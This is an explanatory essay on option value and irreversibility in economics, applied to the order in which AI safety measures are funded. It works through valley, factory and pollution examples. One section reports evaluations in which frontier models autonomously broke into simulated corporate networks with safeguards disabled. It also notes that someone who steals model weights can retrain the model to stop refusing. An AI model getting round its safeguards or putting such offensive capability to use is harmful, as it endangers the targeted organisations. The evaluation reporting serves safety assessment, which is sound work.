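# Option value and irreversibility in deciding which AI safety measures to buy first

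## Why does the order of AI safety measures matter?

AI safety measures are precautions that developers, governments and charitable funders take against harm from artificial intelligence. They include tests of a model before its release, security for the computers that store it, filters that block dangerous requests, laws, inspection bodies, and compensation for people an AI system has hurt. Nobody can afford all of them at once, so somebody has to decide which to buy first. A common rule is to start with whatever gives the most benefit per dollar. This works well enough when a measure will be worth about as much next year as it is today, but many AI safety measures lose value if they are delayed. The same money buys much less protection once a capability has spread or a thief has copied a model's files.

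Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s, mostly with forests and factories in mind. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit analysis handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), traces the theory to work published in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry. They studied quasi-option value, the value of what one will learn if one has not yet taken the irreversible step.

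The buyer of AI safety measures might be a ministry, a laboratory or a foundation, with a limited budget this year and another expected next year. It does not know when a dangerous capability will appear, or whether one will. Buying early raises the risk of paying for measures that nobody ever needs, while waiting for proof raises the risk of missing the period in which a measure would have worked. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out mild, but they may be unable to undo the warming if it turns out severe, and damage builds up while they wait to find out.

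### The vocabulary

A household with a small child supplies an everyday example of each term.

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that would let the system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. For a young child, the equivalent might be opening the front door alone. *Arrival* is the date on which any AI system first has a given dangerous capability. This may be before anyone notices, just as a child may be able to open the door some days before a parent finds out. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many others, as when one child at a nursery works out the latch on the gate and most of the class can open it within a week.

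The *window* is the period in which a buyer can still pay for a measure and have it take effect. For the parents, that is the time left to fit a bolt high on the door. *Lead time* is the gap between paying for a measure and its taking effect, which here is the three weeks before the locksmith can come. Lead time makes the window close earlier, so the last useful day to call the locksmith is three weeks before the child can reach the handle.

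A *sunk cost* is spending that the buyer cannot recover if the measure proves unnecessary, such as the locksmith's fee when the child never shows any interest in the door. The OECD chapter gives the commercial example of equipment that cannot be converted to another use, and cites fishing fleets as the standard case. *Irreversibility* means that no later action restores the earlier state, as when the child learns how the latch works. The chapter also notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A forest cleared for farming, for example, may grow back with different ecological features. Similarly, a developer that regrets a release can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies of a model with *open weights*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because those copies are on other people's machines.

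### Expected value and discounting

Economists compare measures with uncertain payoffs by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of preventing $300 million of harm has an expected value of 0.1 × $300 million = $30 million. Discounting then converts later sums into today's money. At 5% interest a year, $95.24 grows to $100 in a year, so $100 due in a year is worth $95.24 now. In general, an amount A due in t years, at a yearly rate r, has a present value of A / (1 + r)^t. At 5%, a benefit of $100 ten years away is worth about $61 now.

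Both calculations need inputs that AI policy often lacks. For example, there is no long record of stolen AI models from which to estimate the probability of theft. Climate economists have a similar problem with catastrophes whose size, timing and likelihood are all unknown, a condition the OECD chapter calls "pure uncertainty". Rough guesses can still be useful if whoever makes them checks whether different guesses would change the decision.

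### Two measures, bought in two orders

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file containing them and enough computers can run the model. Securing the weights means making that file very hard to steal, for example by encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the protections the company adopted for its GPT-6 Astra model. Weight security is an *expiring measure*, a safety measure that loses most of its value if it is adopted too late. Once someone has stolen a copy of the weights, better security does nothing about that copy.

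A compensation scheme for victims of AI accidents or attacks is a *durable measure*, meaning it is worth about as much if the buyer waits. A legislature can set up a fund after the harm and pay people for losses they suffered before the fund existed.

Some invented figures, all in today's money, show how this affects the ranking. Each measure costs $10 million, and the budget covers one this year and the other next year. A theft of the weights would cause $300 million of harm. Without better security, the chance of a harmful theft is 8% this year and 2% next year. The chance falls because models that anyone can download will have nearly caught up by next year, so the stolen weights would add little. Security that stops every theft is therefore worth (0.08 + 0.02) × $300 million = $30 million if bought now and 0.02 × $300 million = $6 million if bought in a year. The compensation scheme is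 worth $40 million if bought now and $38 million if bought in a year, because early victims would still be paid, only later.

| Order of purchase | Benefit of this year's purchase | Benefit of next year's purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, then security | $40 million | $6 million | $46 million |
| Security, then compensation | $30 million | $38 million | $68 million |

When the buyer will eventually get both measures, the order should depend on how much value each loses by waiting. A year's delay reduces the value of security by $24 million and the value of compensation by $2 million, so security should come first. The usual rule puts compensation first because it yields $4 of benefit per dollar today, while security yields $3. Following that rule costs $22 million because benefit per dollar today doesn't measure what each will be worth later. Ordinary discounting matters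 much less than the closing window. A 5% rate reduces a benefit by about a twentieth over a year, while the closing window removes four fifths of security's benefit.

Lead time reduces the value of security. If the new security took six months to install, and the risk of theft were even across each year, half of the most dangerous year would pass before it worked. Security paid for today would then be worth $18 million instead of $30 million, though it would still be the first measure to buy.

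This result depends on the second budget arriving. A funder that will only ever have $10 million should buy the compensation scheme, because its $40 million benefit exceeds the alternative's $30 million. Delay can also make a compensation scheme less effective. A developer that owes damages may be bankrupt by the time the law requires it to pay. And if the scheme is partly meant to make developers careful, it has to exist before they make their choices, even though payments for harm can be arranged later.

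### Collingridge's dilemma

Finding out more before spending is difficult, for a reason David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change the course of a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his illustrations was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century that took the dust from untarred roads to be the most serious problem with the motor car. The commissioners were in a far better position than any later government to shape how Britain used cars, but they had little idea what they should change.

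For a buyer of safety measures, the Collingridge dilemma means that information about what to buy tends to arrive as the chance to buy it disappears. Waiting improves the choice among measures that will still be available later, and has little downside. For measures that won't be, the buyer may learn which ones it needed only after it can no longer get them. Collingridge thought trying to forecast better was mostly hopeless, so he advised people to favour decisions whose mistakes they could detect and correct later.

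The dilemma is only a tendency, though, and people sometimes see a danger before it is entrenched. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger levels for its models. By OpenAI's account, this was well before any model came near those levels in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Setting the levels early took little effort and gave the company something to measure its models against as they improved.

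### What has already arrived

Some of the dangers described as having an "uncertain arrival" are no longer purely hypothetical. As of December 2026, the danger from hacking is already real, the danger from biological weapons is partly real, and people disagree about whether the danger from AI that speeds up AI research is still hypothetical.

OpenAI rates a model Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework, if the model can either find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The company's GPT-5.6 models did not reach this level. OpenAI says that in tests they found flaws and pieces of working attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves. Their successor, GPT-6 Astra,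 released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model rated Critical.

Later results from the UK government's AI Security Institute point the same way. The institute tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant any route in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models got through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18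 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Some of the test conditions made the model's task easier. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 also reports. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. It is a better guide to what a thief could do, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has nonetheless treated the shift in capability as real. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh told all organisations that frontier models change their calculation of risk.

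Open-weight models are quickly catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute compared them on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the narrower gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the gap could widen again for harder skills, but it gives a sense of how much time there may be for a measure that has to come before these abilities spread.

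Biological risk is less settled. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. It put its November model, Mythos 5.2, in the same category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but was less sure of the method behind it. He quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific design tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for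 an earlier model, yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would catch the decisive step before it happened. Outside testers at SecureBio found something similar in OpenAI's newest model. Their *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes strong performance in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

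The argument is strongest for AI that accelerates AI research, because such AI could make every other capability arrive sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, making it the first model the company has released with that rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI for admitting this. He was harsher about Anthropic, which had decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the company's threshold for automated research. He contrasted that decision with an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A buyer waiting for this capability to arrive before spending would have had to choose between the developer's judgment and the evaluator's estimate.

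## What is option value under irreversibility, and how is it calculated?

Waiting for better evidence has value as well as drawbacks, and economists worked out how to calculate that value by thinking about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its expected net benefit, so an efficient policy would restrict the project somewhat. Henry named a similar result the "irreversibility effect".

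Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. It can leave the valley alone now and still flood it in ten years, but it can't restore the old valley after flooding it. A standard cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average, which amounts to assuming that whoever decides in ten years will know no more than the ministry knows today. This undervalues preservation because it leaves out the chance to learn something and act on it. The estimate for flooding now has no such error, since there is nothing left to decide afterwards, so the analysis is biased towards the irreversible choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he and generations of other analysts had taken this shortcut.

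An AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights this year or next has a choice of the same form.

Even a planner who is indifferent to risk, and so values a coin toss for $100 at exactly $50, makes this mistake and gains by correcting it. An older idea with almost the same name does depend on risk aversion. Economists used "option value" for the extra amount a cautious person might pay for guaranteed access to something they may never want, such as a national park. If a visit would be worth $100 to someone who has an even chance of wanting one, the expected benefit is $50. If that person would pay $55 today for guaranteed entry, the extra $5 is option value in the older sense. Fisher points out that this quantity involves no learning over time and can be negative. Arrow and Fisher called their own idea "quasi-option value" to distinguish it, though many later writers dropped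 the prefix.

### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) describes a planner who manages a tract of wild land over two periods. The planner develops a share d₁ of the land now and can develop a further share d₂ later. Neither share can be negative, so developed land can never become wild again. The present benefit, B₁(d₁), is known. The future benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on the total share developed by then and on an unknown fact, θ, such as whether a plant on the land yields a medicine.

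The argument rests on two further assumptions. The first is that benefits rise or fall in proportion to the land developed, so the best plan is always to develop everything or nothing. The second is that the planner learns θ before the second period, however much land is developed in the first. The argument changes if the planner can learn θ only by developing land.

Three values follow. In these formulas, E[…] means the expected value, and max{…} means the larger of the two items in the braces.

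Develop now: V̂(1) = V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Preserve now, decide later without learning: V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Preserve now, learn θ, then decide: V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The asterisk marks a planner who will learn nothing, and the hat marks one who will learn θ. Developing now has the same value for both, because it leaves no later choice that information could improve. The two formulas for preserving differ only in the order of E and max. The planner who learns nothing averages each action's value across the states and then picks the action with the higher average, while the planner who learns θ picks the better action in each state, and we then average the resulting values.

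Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values, V̂(0) − V∗(0). It can't be negative, since choosing the best action in each state does at least as well on average as choosing one action for all of them. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

### The valley in numbers

Here is an example with invented figures and no discounting. Developing a valley now brings an immediate gain of 10. Later it brings either a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal chance. A valley that stays wild brings 0 in both periods.

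- Developing now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 20.
- Preserving now and deciding later without learning is worth 10. The later gain averages ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10, which is better than 0, so the planner develops in the second period.
- Preserving now and learning first is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30, because the planner develops only if the news is good.

A planner who ignores learning compares 20 with 10 and develops at once, for an apparent advantage of 10. The quasi-option value is 30 − 10 = 20. This is greater than the apparent advantage, so the planner should wait.

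Quasi-option value can also be used as a charge on development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe it as a "shadow tax", a notional fee that leads a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Without the tax, this planner would develop the valley for any gain today above 0, while a planner who expects to learn would require a gain above 20. A tax of 20 leads the first planner to the same decision as the second.

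The figure of 20 assumes that the planner will learn the truth for certain, and less reliable evidence is worth less. Suppose a study gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever state is true. After a favourable result, the expected gain from developing is 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 40 = 35. After an unfavourable one it is −15, so the planner leaves the valley alone. Each result is equally likely, so preserving the valley and waiting for the study is worth ½ × 35 = 17.5, which is less than the 20 from developing now. The study would have to be right at least 80% of the time for waiting to be worth at least as much as developing now. Whether to delay an AI release to test the model likewise depends on how accurate the tests are, and a quasi-option value that assumes perfect tests will be too high.

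Fisher and Hanemann tried the method on a partly real case, a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to make a cheaper crop. The economists assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion. Developing the land had a 90% chance of some benefit and a best case of $7 billion. On average, future development was worth $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion for future preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so the planner should have developed at once only if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. They admitted to "cheating" a little, since the plant's discoverers had already removed part of the uncertainty. The result also depends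 on guessed probabilities, but it shows that learning can matter even when the irreversible choice is well ahead on average.

### A positive value does not forbid development

Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preserving can be, so it is sometimes right to start an irreversible project immediately. Some readers have concluded instead that such projects should always wait. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note was a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who they thought had confused the two quantities. If developing the valley gained 35 today instead of 10, developing now would be worth 45 and learning first would still be worth 30. Quasi-option value would still be 20, but the planner should develop immediately. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974, arguing that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits and that the planner then weighs what remains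 against the costs as usual.

They did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it. Only planners who started from averages need to add it as a correction. If a planner has already worked out that learning first is worth 30, that figure includes the value of learning, and adding another 20 would count it twice.

The equality between the shadow tax and the value of learning also depends on the all-or-nothing assumption. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, studied a planner who can develop any share of the land, with each further hectare adding less benefit than the one before. He proved that a planner who expects to learn never develops more in the first period than one who doesn't, and develops strictly less if there is a real chance of regretting the development.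 But the two quantities differ in this model, because the tax applies only to the last hectare developed, while the value of learning applies to the whole plan. The tax equals the expected loss from that hectare in the states where the planner would undo the development if that were possible. For AI policy, how much to do now may be a more realistic question than whether to do it, since a developer can release a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone.

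### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Business economists came to a similar idea from the theory of finance. A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. Similarly, a company that could build a factory can pay the building cost and receive the factory, or wait to see whether factories become more valuable. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this "real options" approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

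The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the value of postponing an irreversible step and learning more, minus the value of the best final choice available now, which is either to go ahead today or never to go ahead. In the valley, developing today is worth 20 and never developing is worth 0, so the best final choice now is worth 20. Waiting and learning is worth 30, so the Dixit–Pindyck option value is 30 − 20 = 10, half the quasi-option value.

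Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the two numbers fit together. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to preserve. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what preserving adds, net of what the planner gives up, for someone who will learn. To get from one to the other he adds a third quantity, the *simple option value*, which is the worth of being able to develop later without having learned anything. In the valley this is 10 − 0 = 10. The ordinary net present value, which compares developing now with never developing, is 20 − 0 = 20. When waiting is the right choice and the net present value is positive, the relation is:

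Dixit–Pindyck value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value = 20 + 10 − 20 = 10

If going ahead now beats waiting, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because nobody has to use an option that would make them worse off.

Traeger shows that a project should go ahead only when its net present value exceeds the sum of its quasi-option value and simple option value. In the valley, the net present value is 20 and the sum is 30, so the project fails this test. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone would wrongly suggest a tie, because both are 20. The earlier comparison of 20 with 10 was correct because the 10 is the advantage of developing now over developing later, which already has the simple option value subtracted.

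Discounting can make investing now better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. Investing now has an expected net value of 1. A planner who waits to learn the payoff invests only if it is 4, which has an expected net value of ½ × 3 = 1.5, but one period later. If a unit of benefit next period is worth less than two thirds of a unit today, investing now is better, although the quasi-option value is still positive.

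### Are the two values the same?

For some years economists disagreed about whether the two option values were the same. Fisher argued that they were formally equivalent. He reasoned that postponement has value only because the investor learns something, and information has value only because the investor can postpone. If he was right, environmental economists could use the large body of results on financial options.

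Fisher's proof wrote the Dixit–Pindyck value as the difference between two maxima, one for an investor who learns and one for an investor who doesn't. Both maxima include the value of investing immediately, so he cancelled it. That step is valid only if both investors would wait. In the valley, the planner who learns nothing would develop immediately, so the difference is 30 − 20 = 10, while Fisher's formula gives 30 − 10 = 20.

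Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is what the planner gains or loses by delaying without learning anything. In the valley example, developing now is worth 20 and developing later is worth 10, so the pure postponement value is −10. Adding that to the quasi-option value of 20 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 10 again. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann option values equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to what each school assumes about a planner who will not learn. The environmental economists assume that this planner preserves the land in the first period, while Dixit and Pindyck assume that the planner invests.

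The 2015 conference paper *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* reports that Fisher conceded the point in 2005, and argues that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger views it more favorably. He finds the Dixit–Pindyck value simpler as a decision rule, but thinks the quasi-option value and simple option value show more clearly what the planner is trading off. Comparing 20 with 30 is probably the safest way to decide what to do, since both schools agree on those two numbers.

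### What should the planner pay to find out?

Suppose the planner could commission a study that reveals θ for certain, and would never learn θ without it. The study is worth at most 10, because the planner would get 20 without it by developing at once, and 30 minus its price with it. This is less than the quasi-option value, which is 20.

Decision theorists call this smaller number the value of information. It compares the best plan with learning to the best plan without it, and lets the first-period choice differ between the two. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is never less than the value of information. Learning can look more valuable under quasi-option value because it is compared with a plan that preserves the land, even where a planner without information would do better by developing.

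The table changes only what the planner gains by developing today. A negative figure might mean that builders are unusually expensive this year.

| Gain today from developing | Develop now | Preserve, no learning | Preserve and learn | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 45 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
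| −15 | −5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

If the gain is 35, the planner develops regardless of what the study finds, so the study is worth nothing. If the gain is 10, the study changes the first-period choice and is worth something, but less than 20. If there is a loss of 15, the planner would preserve the land for now with or without the study, and the two values are equal.

Hanemann's floor holds under his own definition. The 2015 conference paper says he was wrong, citing cases like the last row, where the Dixit–Pindyck value of 30 exceeds the quasi-option value of 20. But this objection treats the Dixit–Pindyck value as the value of information, and the two differ in that row. Hanemann's planner without information can still develop in the second period, which is worth 10, while Dixit and Pindyck's alternative allows development only now or never, which is worth 0.

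The value of information is the right limit on an AI safety funder's research budget. Quasi-option value may be large simply because the funder has compared learning with a plan it would never have followed.

### How much must a project be worth before one commits?

When an investor is able to wait and can't recover the money once it is spent, investing now uses up the option to invest later, and that lost option is part of the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that the usual business-school rule, to invest when a project is worth at least what it costs, is wrong in these cases because it leaves out the value of the option.

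His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At 10% interest, the factory is worth $1,100, so building now yields $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the plan is worth $386 in today's money, so the flexibility is worth $86. The full cost of building today is the $800 plus the $386 option the company gives up, or $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. The company should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

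Real prices keep moving, and a longer model deals with that. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project whose value drifts up and down at random, and illustrated it with a government that wants to cut a canal through the Everglades. They found that with quite ordinary assumptions it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. In Pindyck's version, the investor should commit when the project's value reaches

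critical value = cost × β / (β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the safe interest rate, σ (sigma) measures how much the project's value typically fluctuates in a year, and δ (delta) is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of the project's value. That cost might be lost income or ground lost to competitors. With r and δ both at 4%, as Pindyck sets them, the formula has these results:

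| Yearly fluctuation in value (σ) | Value needed before investing, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2.76 |
| 40% | 3.73 |

The margin grows with uncertainty even if the investor is indifferent to risk. More uncertainty makes the opportunity more valuable and makes the investor slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, but uncertainty about future prices had risen.

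The margin shrinks when waiting loses more of the project's value. With σ at 20%, raising δ from 4% to 8% lowers the multiple from 2.00 to 1.39. If waiting lost half the project's value each year, the multiple would be about 1.04, and the ordinary rule would be nearly right. A buyer of AI safety measures therefore shouldn't require every measure to have expected benefits of double its cost. That may be a fair test for a durable measure whose benefits are very uncertain, but the option to wait is worth very little for an expiring measure, such as the weight security in the earlier example, which lost four fifths of its value in a year.

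When there is no market to observe, the exact multiples are less reliable than the direction of the effect. An oil company can look up the price of oil and use traded assets to estimate a suitable discount rate, but there is no quoted price for protection against the theft of an AI model. Pindyck says that without such assets there is no theory of the correct discount rate, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about the investor's preferences.

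Irreversibility can also count against a precaution. Money spent on a safety measure may be as hard to recover as money spent on a factory, so the reasons for waiting to flood a valley can also be reasons for waiting to buy the measure.

### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) identifies the kind of uncertainty that makes an investor wait, which is the risk that the investment will turn out to be a mistake. The rule is to invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability of a mistake multiplied by its expected size. For the valley, the cost of delay is the 10 that development would gain today. A mistake has a probability of one half and a size of 40, so the expected loss is 20. Since 10 is less than 20, the planner waits.

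The possible gain of 60 doesn't appear in that sum. If it were 600, developing now would be worth 10 + 300 − 20 = 290 and learning first would be worth 300, so waiting would still be better by 10. If the gain stayed at 60 but the possible loss fell from 40 to 10, developing now would be worth 35 and learning first would still be worth 30, so the planner should go ahead. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the 1983 version of his article. Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* that if the good news comes, the investor collects the profits that follow it whether the investment was early or late. Those profits therefore cancel out of the comparison, and the two plans differ only in what happens before the good news.

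A project's expected value is therefore a poor guide to whether to start it now. Developing the valley with a possible gain of 600 is worth 290 today but should wait. Developing a different valley gains 10 today and later brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 18. Starting now is worth only 6, but that is more than the 5 from waiting to learn the later outcome, so it should go ahead. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since Bernanke proved that it holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

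The principle concerns the choice between acting now and waiting. It doesn't always describe quasi-option value, which Hanemann distinguished from Bernanke's concept. If the valley's possible loss were 80 instead of 40, the later payoff from development would average −10, so a planner who learned nothing would never develop it. Learning gives that planner the chance to discover that development is worthwhile, and the quasi-option value is half of the good outcome's payoff, ½ × 60 = 30.

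Bernanke's reasoning also assumes that the opportunity will still exist after the wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the planner loses the right to develop while the study is under way. With a possible gain of 60, waiting is now worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is still more than the 20 from developing now. With a possible gain of 600, waiting is worth 0.8 × 300 = 240 and developing now is worth 290, so the planner should not wait. The size of the possible gain matters again because the planner could lose it by waiting. McDonald and Siegel similarly found that the more likely a project is to suddenly become worthless, the smaller the margin an investor should require before committing.

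## When does irreversibility not favour caution?

Buyers of protection often can't get their money back if the protection proves unnecessary. The option to delay this sunk cost therefore favours waiting until the need is clearer, while the option to avoid lasting harm favours acting now.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, uses the term "sunk benefit" for the lasting harm that an early policy prevents. Standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out the irreversibility of both costs and benefits, so it overvalues policies whose costs are sunk and undervalues policies that prevent permanent damage. Most environmental policies have both features.

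### The valley with two changes

In the valley example, developing now was worth 20 and waiting to learn was worth 30. Those figures are based on the assumptions that nobody could restore the valley and that leaving it alone cost nothing.

Suppose first that the planner can restore the valley at a cost of c. After bad news, the planner would pay c instead of losing 40, so developing now is worth 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × c = 40 − c/2. This is more than 30 whenever c is below 20. If restoration costs 12, for example, developing now is worth 34, and the planner should go ahead despite an even chance of having to restore the valley later.

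Now suppose that the valley cannot be restored once developed, but that the planner must spend an unrecoverable amount k to keep it wild, perhaps on fire breaks. Waiting is then worth 30 − k, which is less than the 20 from developing now if k is above 10.

The two changes reinforce each other. With both, the planner should develop now if the restoration cost c is less than 20 + 2k, where k is the cost of preservation. If preservation costs 5, the highest acceptable restoration cost rises from 20 to 30.

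### What the climate models found

Global warming involves both kinds of irreversibility, because emissions can do lasting damage and capital invested in pollution control can be wasted. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) models a planner who weighs these two risks over two periods, with some learning in between. According to Pindyck's summary in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), which risk mattered more depended on how fast greenhouse gases decay compared with how fast pollution-control equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions. Kolstad had found in 1992 that faster learning called for lower initial emissions if no costs were sunk, but could call for either higher or lower initial emissions if some were.

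Pindyck's 2001 example shows how closely balanced the cases for acting now and for waiting can be. A pollutant enters the environment at a rate of 300,000 tons a year, and every ton present does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the damage per ton will change to either $10 or $30 a year, with equal chance, and stay there. A policy that ends all emissions costs $2 billion, which cannot be recovered. With interest at 4% and the pollutant decaying at 2% a year, the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage. On an ordinary analysis, the policy should be adopted at once, for an expected net gain of $0.5 billion.

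The alternative is to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if damage turns out to be high. The expected saving from waiting is

K × (1 − ½e^(−rT))

where K is the cost of the policy, r is the interest rate and T is the delay in years. There is an even chance of never paying K, and otherwise society pays it ten years later. This saving comes to $1.330 billion. Waiting also causes $1.243 billion of extra damage, partly from ten more years of emissions and partly from the emissions that continue afterwards if damage is low. Waiting therefore wins by $87 million, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

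| Assumptions | Saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait, by $87 million |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2% | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now, by $162 million |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait, by $506 million |
| Society can cancel the policy and recover 90% of its cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act now, by $98 million |

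The third row may be surprising because the argument for waiting is stronger even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the mirror image of Bernanke's. If damage turns out to be high, society adopts the policy whether or not it waited. It would regret adopting the policy early only if damage turned out to be low. A wider spread around the same average makes the low-damage case lower, which increases that regret.

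Cheap first steps favour acting now. Pindyck also let the planner choose how much to cut emissions, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the one before. Waiting was worth $68 million more than acting now when the first ton cost about $4,000 to eliminate, but $76 million less when it cost about $1,000.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) presents an earlier model in which the damage per ton fluctuates at random forever and the planner can adopt the policy at any date. With fluctuations of 20% a year, the planner should wait until damage reaches $32 per ton before adopting a policy that would break even at $16. More uncertainty always raises this threshold in the model. Adopting the policy commits society to the cost of a permanent cut in emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck admits that treating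 the whole cost as sunk may be extreme.

Larger models mostly agreed that sunk costs matter more. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* adapted a well-known model of the climate and the economy so that the planner gradually learns whether warming is a big or small problem. According to Pindyck's survey, only the irreversibility of the equipment affected the best policy, because warming was slow enough for later planners to compensate with slightly deeper cuts. Kolstad's results also suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one. Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning* added learning and irreversibility to another empirical model. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information about damage meant that countries should cut emissions less now.

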